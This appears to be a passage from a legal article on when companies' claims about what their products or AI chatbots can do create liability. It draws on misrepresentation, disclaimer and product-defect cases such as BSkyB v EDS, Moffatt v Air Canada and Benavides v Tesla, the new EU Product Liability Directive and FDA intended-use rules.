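Some capability claims are predictions, and a failed prediction is not necessarily a lie. The English High Court's January 2010 decision in *BSkyB v EDS* shows when a prediction can be fraudulent. According to SCL's *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), the broadcaster Sky chose the IT company EDS in 2000 to build a customer management system. The contract budgeted £47.6 million and set a launch date of July 2001, with completion by March 2002. Sky said the work was not finished until 2006, at a cost of about £265 million.

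Sky alleged five kinds of misrepresentation, about EDS's staff, timetable, costs, technology and methods. Out-Law News (2010) reported that Sky had complained about EDS describing the system as "proven leading-edge technology". Sky proved only the misrepresentation about the timetable.

The judge treated the promised dates as implying that EDS had properly analysed how long the work would take and, at the time it gave them, had reasonable grounds for thinking it could finish by then. But nobody had worked out what had to be done before launch, in what order or by how many people. Joe Galloway, the managing director who led the bid, had started from the date Sky wanted and made the plan fit. DWW's *Case Comment BSkyB Ltd & Anor v HP Enterprise Services UK Ltd* (2010) quotes the judge's finding that Galloway knew the programme was "a marketing/sales ploy for the client", and describes internal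 emails in which the delivery team urged the sales team to be more realistic.

Galloway also lied in court about his education. He claimed an MBA from a college that existed only as a website, and Sky's barrister obtained the same degree for a dog. DWW thinks the judge would probably not have found fraud without this perjury. Without that finding, EDS would have paid far less, because the contract capped damages for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation at £30 million but did not cap them for fraud. The case settled for £318 million.

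By the same reasoning, a developer that tells hospitals its next model will match radiologists by spring implies that it has grounds for the prediction. Its engineers' emails and unpublished test results would show whether it had them. If the engineers had good reason to expect that performance and the model fell short, the prediction was wrong but not a misrepresentation.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

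In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the false statement came from the chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund, though it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

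Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had to take reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare.

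The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The law professor Steve Hedley (2024) cautioned in an email to fellow scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, that it was a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Rivers, who decided the case, had no evidence of how Air Canada built or tested the chatbot, so he inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. Moffatt also did not rely on a claim about how capable the chatbot was. The chatbot was believable because it was on Air Canada's website, answering a question about the airline's own fares. OpenAI has no such authority over a user's medical condition, so a user suing over medical advice needs another reason why relying on it was reasonable. A published comparison of the chatbot with physicians could supply one.

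The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, has since answered the question more fully in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (July 2026). The statement is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). As Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains, a company can be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it holds the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, or represents, expressly or by implication, that the chatbot's statements are true. A company that only passes on output as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The Taskforce also thinks courts should look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than in the output itself. On that approach,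 Rivers would have needed to know much more about how Air Canada had prepared its chatbot.

A developer that advertises that its chatbot writes better answers than physicians may have implied that those answers are true. The best argument for this reading is that people go to physicians to find out what is true. The developer can reply that physicians make mistakes too, and that it labels the output as AI-generated. A court could quite easily find an implied statement that the answers are generally reliable. A user would then have to prove that they are not, which would take more than one bad answer.

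The Taskforce is also cautious about negligence suits against developers of general-purpose models. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce considers these developers unlikely to be liable in most circumstances for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Neither "unforeseeable" nor "insufficiently tested" describes medical use of ChatGPT well, given OpenAI's published user numbers and advertised tests.

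### What a disclaimer can undo

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, advise companies to make clear that a chatbot is AI, that it may be wrong and that its views are not the company's own. Such a warning can defeat a misrepresentation claim because it changes what a reasonable person would believe, and it works best when it is specific. In *Baughn v. Honda*, a Washington case on Justia, Honda had warned against riding its small trail bike on public roads. Boys who ignored the warning were hurt when they hit a truck, and the court held that Honda was not responsible. OpenAI's instruction not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice is vaguer, and it concerns a use that OpenAI encourages.

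Disclaimers are weaker against express warranties. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a court reads the warranty and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can, and otherwise the disclaimer has no effect. A seller that prints "detects 97% of strokes" on the box cannot cancel that claim with "no warranties, express or implied" on a sheet inside. A clause stating that the written contract is the whole agreement may protect the seller better, because courts often refuse to let earlier statements add to such a contract. According to Building Law Monthly's *The Scope of an Entire Agreement Clause*, the judge in the Sky case held that EDS's clause of this kind ruled out any side agreement or extra warranty but, as worded, did not block a claim for negligent misrepresentation.

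*Sampson v. HeartWise* tested a division of responsibility between a software company and a clinic. HeartWise licensed a heart-screening programme to clinics, whose staff ran up to 31 tests and sent in the measurements. HeartWise's software marked each one normal or abnormal. Its brochure offered "comprehensive screening" and promised to end "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Josh Sampson, aged 29, went to a HeartWise clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died of a congenital heart condition on 5 October.

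His widow sued HeartWise for negligence and fraud. The negligence claim failed partly because the licence left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", so interpreting scans and diagnosing patients were the doctors' job. HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and use accurate protocols, but she had not alleged that it failed to do either, or that it designed the programme badly. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the case as an example of how a contract can protect a developer.

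The firm does not mention that the court revived the fraud claim. Sampson's mother recalled the family looking at HeartWise's website together before they booked, and the court thought a jury could conclude that the website had helped persuade him. The court did not decide whether the website was false or had caused his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. Justice Cook dissented, noting that Sampson wrote on the clinic's form that he had heard about it from his sister, who was a nurse, and did not tick the box for the internet. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson had already arrived for his appointment when he read its sign and brochure.

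A licence between two businesses can settle which of them interprets a scan, but it gives patients no warning that the website exaggerates. Such a licence would also help OpenAI less against Winters than it helped HeartWise against Sampson, because there was no doctor acting as an intermediary between ChatGPT and Winters.

Some disclaimers fail however they are worded. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and did not notice that missing chimney breasts had left its chimneys unsupported. The buyer relied on the report, and a chimney later fell through the roof. The surveyor had disclaimed responsibility, as the bank did in *Hedley Byrne*, but by then the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 required such notices to be reasonable. The House of Lords held the surveyor liable after considering, among other things, the parties' bargaining power, the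 difficulty of the task, and whether the buyer could realistically have paid for other advice. A user of a free AI product who can't afford a doctor resembles that buyer, although diagnosing a stranger by text message is harder than the surveyor's task.

Business customers can sometimes use the 1977 Act too. In *Kingsway Hall Hotel v Red Sky* (2010), described by SCL, a hotel won more than £110,000 over booking software that was very difficult to operate. The judge refused to enforce the seller's limit on damages, partly because the seller had failed to provide information.

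The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now gives British consumers further protection. A business cannot use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A statement it makes to a consumer about its service can become a term of their contract if the consumer takes the statement into account, subject to any qualification the business gives on the same occasion. A warning next to the claim therefore carries more weight than one the consumer finds later in the terms of use.

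American protection is patchier. The Uniform Commercial Code presumes that a limit on damages for injuries from consumer goods is unconscionable, but that rule may not cover online services. California, where Winters is suing, bars companies from contracting out of liability for their own fraud. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), its supreme court also struck down a release that a hospital required a patient to sign before treatment, partly because the service was important, the hospital treated the public generally, and the patient had little bargaining power. Winters could make much the same argument against OpenAI's liability cap, which is part of the non-negotiable terms of a service open to nearly anyone. OpenAI would answer that a chatbot is a convenience rather than a necessity like hospital care.

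### Why other users gain so little

These rules can be generous to someone who believed a false claim, but they seldom help other users, mainly because of the reliance requirement. The fraud claim over Sampson's death survived because his mother remembered the family reading a website around the breakfast table. Most people who ask a chatbot about a pain could not produce a witness like that, and many never saw the developer's claims. People who don't use the product are in an even worse position. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, over a crash that killed one person outside the car and injured another, the judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim before trial but let the design and warning claims go to a jury.

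A developer can also comply with this body of law by changing its words without changing its product. EDS could have avoided liability for fraud by offering Sky a later date, and Air Canada could have avoided liability by correcting one sentence about refunds. If a developer withdraws its comparison with physicians, later users have less reason to trust the chatbot, but its ability to recognise a clot doesn't improve.

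Courts also tend to treat exaggeration and bad work as separate issues. In *HeartWise*, the widow's experts testified that the programme was less comprehensive than advertised. The court thought this might matter to her fraud claim but not to her negligence claim. In the Sky case, the judge found that EDS had also failed to use reasonable skill and care, because it had managed, documented and staffed the project badly. He measured that work against good industry practice, not against what Galloway had told Sky.

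Misrepresentation law can still improve a product indirectly. A company that has to check a claim before making it may find a fault and fix it for everyone, and the £318 million settlement gave software sellers a strong reason to check. English law might go further. Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that a chatbot provider's duty over negligent misstatements should depend heavily on how the provider has represented the chatbot's abilities. If a company markets an "intelligent assistant", he suggests, its duty may cover information and advice at the level of a human secretary, and a general disclaimer should not eliminate that duty. A user would still need to have relied on the chatbot's answer, but perhaps would not have to prove they had read the marketing. On that view, a comparison with physicians could raise the standard even for users who never saw it, but no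 English court has yet ruled on the point.

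## Product defects and what buyers were led to expect

Someone injured by a defective product can sue its maker without proving that anyone relied on the maker's claims. Product liability can therefore help people who lose under misrepresentation law, including bystanders who never used the product. The maker's claims can still affect how safe the product has to be.

Florida courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. A product can pass one test and fail the other. A buyer can see that a table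 saw has no blade guard, so the saw is no more dangerous than he expects, but it could still fail the risk-utility test if a cheap guard would have prevented most injuries.

### How advertising enters the tests

In *Leichtamer v. American Motors* (1981), a Jeep pitched over on a steep off-road slope, its roll bar gave way, and two passengers were seriously injured. American Motors had designed the roll bar for sideways rolls and had not tested it for this kind of accident, but its television advertisements showed Jeeps driving up and down steep hills. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the passengers' award and called advertising the "guiding force" on what consumers expect of a product's safety.

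*Denny v. Ford Motor Company* (1995) shows how advertising can lead to different results under the two tests. Nancy Denny's Ford Bronco II rolled over when she braked hard to avoid a deer. Ford argued that the vehicle's height and narrow track, which made it likely to roll, also made it useful off the road. The jury found that the design was not defective under the risk-utility test, but that Ford had broken an implied promise that the vehicle was fit for ordinary use. New York's highest court held that the two findings were consistent. Ford had promoted the Bronco II for everyday driving, so the jury could find it unsafe for that use even if its off-road advantages justified the design.

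Promotion can matter under the risk-utility test too, because it affects how people foreseeably use a product. If advertisements encourage drivers to look away from the road, a design that monitors their attention becomes more valuable. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement of product liability, which favours the risk-utility test, includes expectations created by marketing among the factors to weigh. The Florida Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), partly because manufacturers do so much to create those expectations.

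### A crash on Card Sound Road

The best-known application of these tests to an automated system is *Benavides v. Tesla*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and adjusted its speed to the traffic ahead. It limited the speed to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

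The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor warned McGee about them. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee activate it on a road that was neither. In the three months he had owned it, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.

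The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, collected years of statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. A Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In September 2016 Musk said that the car should avoid hitting anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and that its braking probably worked better with Autopilot on. The next month he said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash he predicted that, within about a year, human intervention would make driving less safe. He also thought the car would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months.

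The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard any of Musk's statements, and McGee did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to respond to stop signs. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. Other drivers were confused too, though only 47 of 675 (7%) in a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany thought the car could drive itself.

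### The June 2025 order

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case in its favour without a trial. She dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation because she read Florida law as requiring that the injured people themselves had relied on Tesla's statements. The plaintiffs cited cases from other states to argue that McGee's reliance should be enough, but she found that Florida's courts had settled the point against them. She also dismissed a claim of defective manufacture because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design.

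A driver's family may be more likely to succeed with a misrepresentation claim. Genesis Mendoza died in California in 2023 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck. In May 2025, a federal judge let his family pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation based on the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury could hear the case.

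In *Benavides*, Tesla's statements mattered most to the claim that it had failed to warn drivers. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Judge Bloom instead asked whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. The product's name, Musk's statements and a safety report on Tesla's website all suggested that drivers could rely on it, so she left the question to a jury.

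She then reasoned that obviousness depends on what a reasonable person would think, so it was "irrelevant whether McGee was personally aware of Tesla's representation" or had relied on it. Tesla's public statements could therefore affect whether it had to warn drivers, even if McGee had never heard them.

McGee's own knowledge was a separate issue, because a maker need not warn someone who already knows the danger. McGee knew he was responsible for the car. Judge Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but trusts his first mate to take over. A jury could conclude that he knew his duty but not how badly the car might fail if he neglected that duty.

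Tesla also argued that it had given plenty of warnings. Judge Bloom said the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to pay attention but not that they could be hurt or killed if they didn't. She said the manual's warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous". McGee had never read them, which would normally defeat the plaintiffs' claim that they were inadequate. But the manual was available only electronically, and an expert had testified that the warnings were hard to find, so a jury could decide that Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read them. A developer that puts its warnings in its terms of use could face the same argument if users don't read them.

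Marketing played a much smaller part in Judge Bloom's reasoning on design. She relied on experts who said that Tesla should have stopped people from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and monitored drivers' attention better. In her view, a jury could find that the design itself made drivers complacent. She described the dispute as one about whether an ordinary consumer would expect Autopilot to avoid a night-time collision with the side of a car outside its lane, but she did not hold that Tesla's advertising had raised the level of safety required of its design. The order is better authority for using capability claims to decide what a maker must warn about than to decide how well the product must work.

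She also let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In a Florida case against a carmaker, these damages require a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". After an earlier fatal crash, federal investigators had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had the technology to do this but didn't use it, and its public statements had arguably misrepresented the risk.

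### The verdict and the appeal

In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. The law firm Hanson Bridgett writes that the plaintiffs' lawyers argued Tesla had made drivers inattentive by exaggerating what Autopilot could do. Their lead lawyer said in his closing argument that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

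In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, making Tesla's share $42.57 million, according to the Expert Institute. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows how much Tesla's claims about Autopilot contributed to the verdict.

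Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Its best argument was that ordinary consumers do not expect a car to do what "no other car in existence could do". Automatic braking in 2019 responded to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Tesla's evidence was that no car on sale would have stopped in time for the side of a parked vehicle in the dark. McGee was also pressing the accelerator. Tesla said the car had detected the Tahoe only in a "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and cannot operate the brakes.

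This argument is strong on braking but weaker on the plaintiffs' other complaints. In 2019 Cadillac already sold a car that prevented drivers from using its driver-assistance system on unsuitable roads, and four models monitored drivers' attention with cameras. Tesla replied that, of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only the Cadillac had such a restriction, and that it needed one because it allowed hands-free driving. But a feature can be a reasonable alternative design even if most of the industry has not adopted it.

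Tesla's argument also depends on consumers knowing what other cars can do. Most people have never compared emergency braking systems, and they learn about them from the companies that sell them. If Musk says that a car will brake for an alien spaceship, a buyer might reasonably expect it to brake for a Chevrolet. But it would be odd to call a braking system defective because its maker exaggerated, if no engineer could have built a better one. The better complaint would then be that the maker failed to correct the false impression, so the claims belong more naturally in the failure-to-warn part of the case.

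Tesla also objected that the plaintiffs had distracted the jury with Musk's predictions about future cars. That is a fair objection to his remark about the next year's technology, but not to his 2016 claim that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's whole motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

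Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), leading a coalition of business groups, wants the court to throw out the verdict and reject any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and points out that the jury put most of the blame on McGee. The plaintiffs argued at trial that Tesla knew drivers were misusing Autopilot and had the means to restrict it, but kept promoting it instead. McGee's larger share of the blame does not contradict that argument, because a safer design can guard against a driver's carelessness.

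The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million, which would cut the punitive award by more than a third. If it multiplies the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the award would not change. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to restrict this kind of liability died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

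### When promotion cancels a warning

If McGee had read every warning in the manual, Tesla would have had a much better defence, but two California cases suggest that it might still have lost. Both concerned Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that in rare cases stops the bone marrow from making enough blood cells, which is often fatal. The manufacturer, Parke, Davis & Co., printed warnings about this danger while promoting the drug heavily to doctors.

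In *Love v. Wolf* (1964), a patient who had developed the blood disorder sued her doctor and the company. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because of her lawyer's misconduct. But it held that the company could be liable if its promotion had cancelled out the printed warnings by persuading the doctor to disregard them.

In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the California Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding against the company over another patient's death. Her doctor knew about the danger when he prescribed the drug. The court did not think this excused the company, because the company had worked hard to calm doctors' fears, and his decision to prescribe the drug anyway was a foreseeable and intended result of that effort.

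Like the drivers in the AAA Foundation's experiment, the doctor in *Stevens* knew the warning but could still be swayed by praise for the product. Under the court's reasoning, OpenAI could not win just by showing that a user had read its terms of use. A court would also have to consider whether the comparison with physicians had led the user to discount those terms.

The user would still need evidence of that influence. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a widow argued that Pfizer had overpromoted the antidepressant Zoloft before her husband's suicide. A federal judge in California rejected the argument because she could not show the promotion had affected his doctor's decision. A user who had never heard OpenAI's claims would have the same problem. Judge Bloom's ruling on obvious dangers is more favorable to such a user, because it depends on what the public would think.

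### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

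- the product's presentation and characteristics, such as its labelling, technical features and instructions;
- how people can reasonably be expected to use it;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release;
- the needs of the group of users for whom the maker intended it;
- for a product whose whole purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so.

Presentation was already on the list in the previous directive, from 1985. The main change for AI developers is that they can no longer argue that the rules don't cover software. The standard is objective, based on the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, so an injured person need not have seen the maker's claims. According to the new directive's preamble, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 15 also prevents companies from limiting this liability by contract, so a clause like OpenAI's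 $100 cap would not work against an injured European.

Suppose a company launches a symptom checker in Germany in 2027 and claims on the opening screen that it is as reliable as a family doctor. It tells a woman with a swollen calf to rest, and she suffers a clot in the lung. She could argue that the public was entitled to expect the checker to recognise a common warning sign, and the claim on the screen would be good evidence. If the company's president had made the claim only in an interview, it would be harder to treat it as part of the product's presentation.

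The company could respond that its software worked properly and merely supplied bad information, which the preamble says is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Krone* (2021), when it held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a painful reaction. A chatbot's answer is different, because the software generates it in response to a particular person's symptoms, so an error may come from a fault in how the software works. That seems a better view than the company's, but no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot.

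The directive gives makers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is narrower than Tesla's argument that no rival could have prevented the crash. It would seldom help the maker of a chatbot that misses emergencies, since researchers have published tests for such failures.

### Letting a jury infer carelessness

American negligence law has no equivalent of Article 7. Someone harmed by a chatbot normally has to identify something the developer did carelessly, though the company holds most of the evidence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes making this easier. He would keep negligence as the main source of liability for general-purpose models, because it is flexible and accounts for the benefits models bring to people other than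 their users. But he would borrow product liability's "malfunction doctrine", which lets a jury infer a defect when, for example, a new car's brakes fail on an ordinary drive, even if nobody can find the faulty part.

Under Ramakrishnan's version, an injured person could take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaved much like a human committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or if it clearly defied "legitimate expectations of safe performance". A chatbot that tells someone who has taken a dangerous overdose to sleep it off might meet the second condition. The developer could present its safety tests, and the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

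Capability claims could affect which expectations are legitimate. A user has more reason to expect a chatbot to recognise an overdose if the developer has compared it with physicians. The claim would then help the user reach a jury, but the developer would still owe only reasonable care. Using claims this way would be more modest than holding the developer to a physician's standard.

The analogy with brakes is imperfect because a new car's brakes hardly ever fail unless someone has made a mistake, whereas even a carefully built language model sometimes gives a terrible answer. One bad answer is therefore much weaker evidence of carelessness than one brake failure. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would avoid this problem by looking for carelessness in how a company designed and tested its chatbot, but injured people would have difficulty getting the evidence. Ramakrishnan's requirement that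 the failure be clear is a reasonable compromise, as long as courts take it seriously. It would probably cover the overdose, but perhaps not ChatGPT's reassurance to Scott Winters about a tender groin, a symptom that has many harmless causes.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He thinks liability is not enough by itself and that governments urgently need to regulate the most advanced models before harm occurs.

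### Claims, experience or both

People also form expectations of a product by using it. According to Tesla, McGee had driven through the same intersection dozens of times and agreed that the car had stopped there only because he braked. He had learned that it would not stop for the sign. But he still held the more dangerous belief that it would stop for a parked car, which he had presumably never tested.

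Buyers can legitimately expect things of a product that its maker never claimed. They expect a kettle not to explode, for example, though no company advertises this. Similarly, a developer might say nothing about a chatbot's medical skill, and users might come to trust it after a year of good advice. If it then misses an obvious emergency, the developer's silence should not be a complete defence.

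Claims matter most when a product is new or people rarely need the feature. Hardly anyone has been in a Jeep when it rolled over, so buyers' expectations of the roll bar in *Leichtamer* had to come mainly from the bar itself and the advertisements. Most chatbot users have never had a clot in the lung, so a developer's comparison of its chatbot with physicians may be their best evidence of whether the chatbot would recognise one.

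This is a problem in California, where Winters is suing. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a wheel of a driver's Camaro broke loose in a collision and crushed the floor, badly injuring her ankles. The California Supreme Court held that juries should use the consumer-expectations test only when ordinary users know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Few people know from experience how a car's frame should behave in such a crash, or how often a chatbot should recognise a clot. A judge might therefore make Winters use the test that weighs a design's risks against its benefits. That would not necessarily hurt him, because once he proved that the design had caused his injury, OpenAI would have to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

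People's actual expectations can also be a poor standard. Many users know that chatbots make mistakes, so if the law required only the safety they expected, the industry could lower the standard by being unreliable for long enough. The European phrase "entitled to expect" and Ramakrishnan's word "legitimate" both let a court reject expectations that have fallen too low or are too high, such as a belief that software will never make an error.

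One company's advertising can also raise what users expect of another company's product. Suppose a large developer advertises its chatbot as better than doctors, while a small rival describes its own only as a tool for preparing questions before an appointment. A user who has heard the first claim may expect the same skill from both. It would be unfair to hold the rival to a claim it never made, so a court should judge it by its own description, provided that users would see the description and the chatbot behaved accordingly. If the rival's chatbot diagnosed chest pain with complete confidence, its users would be entitled to expect more than the description promised.

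## Intended use in medical device law and off-label promotion

In the United States, a company's description of its software can help decide whether the software is a medical device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its purpose, as an article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates companies that sell devices, and many devices need its permission before they are first sold. A capability claim can therefore increase the testing a product needs, even if no one has been hurt and no user believed the claim.

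### How the FDA works out what a product is for

The FDA can look beyond a maker's stated purpose when it determines a device's intended use. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken remarks, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. It can also consider the maker's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose the maker never advertised. Printing "for entertainment only" on a blood pressure cuff therefore doesn't stop it from being a medical device.

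The FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) limits that last kind of evidence. A properly authorised device doesn't acquire a new intended use solely because the company knows that health care providers use it in some other way. This limit gives OpenAI little protection, because the FDA has not authorised ChatGPT as a device and most people who ask it about their health are not providers. The FDA could cite OpenAI's figure of 230 million weekly health users as evidence of intended use, though the regulation doesn't require it to.

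### What Congress took out of the definition

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Examples in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, show that an app's regulatory status can depend heavily on how the company describes it. An app that claims to manage stress is not a device. An app that tracks sleep, work and exercise, and claims that this may help people live well with anxiety, might be one, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules against it. If the company claims that the app treats an anxiety disorder, that policy no longer applies. The code in all three apps could be nearly identical. According to a table by the Congressional Research Service (2026), only the stress app is protected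 by the statute. The app for living well with anxiety relies on the FDA's discretion, which the agency could withdraw.

The wellness policy also stops protecting a company if its advertising, labelling or interface includes "claims of clinical equivalence, clinical accuracy, medical or clinical grade". A wellness wristband may suggest that its wearer see a professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. This is odd, because a more specific warning would often be more useful to the wearer.

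The exclusion for clinical decision support covers software that advises professionals. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, the software has to meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings;
- it works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results;
- it gives its recommendations to a health care professional;
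- it lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't mainly rely on the software.

Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the professional has no time to check its advice. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider, but a program that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours remains a device. At the March town hall transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they are in a hurry. Another official said that software built on a large language model may qualify for the exclusion if professionals can review the basis for its advice. That condition is hard to meet because a model can generate a convincing explanation that has little to do with how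 it reached its answer. Links to clinical guidelines would at least give the doctor something to check.

In the FDA's view, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, but the agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for much of it. Its separate policy on mobile medical apps, for example, extends enforcement discretion to symptom checkers that turn a checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor.

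### Whoop's blood pressure feature

Whoop, which makes fitness bands, sold a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave members a daily estimate of their blood pressure, without FDA authorisation. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, describes Whoop's position that the feature was wellness software that showed members how blood pressure related to their performance and wellbeing. The FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis" of high and low blood pressure, so anything designed to produce one is a device.

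The agency found support in the design, which placed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge. It thought Whoop's disclaimers could not outweigh that design, and pointed to evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It worried that a falsely low reading would reassure someone who needed treatment, because high blood pressure often has no symptoms.

Whoop's website had listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the band was called the Whoop MG, short for medical grade. The FDA quoted the website's phrase but based its conclusion mainly on what the feature did. On that reasoning, Whoop would have needed authorisation even if its marketing had been modest.

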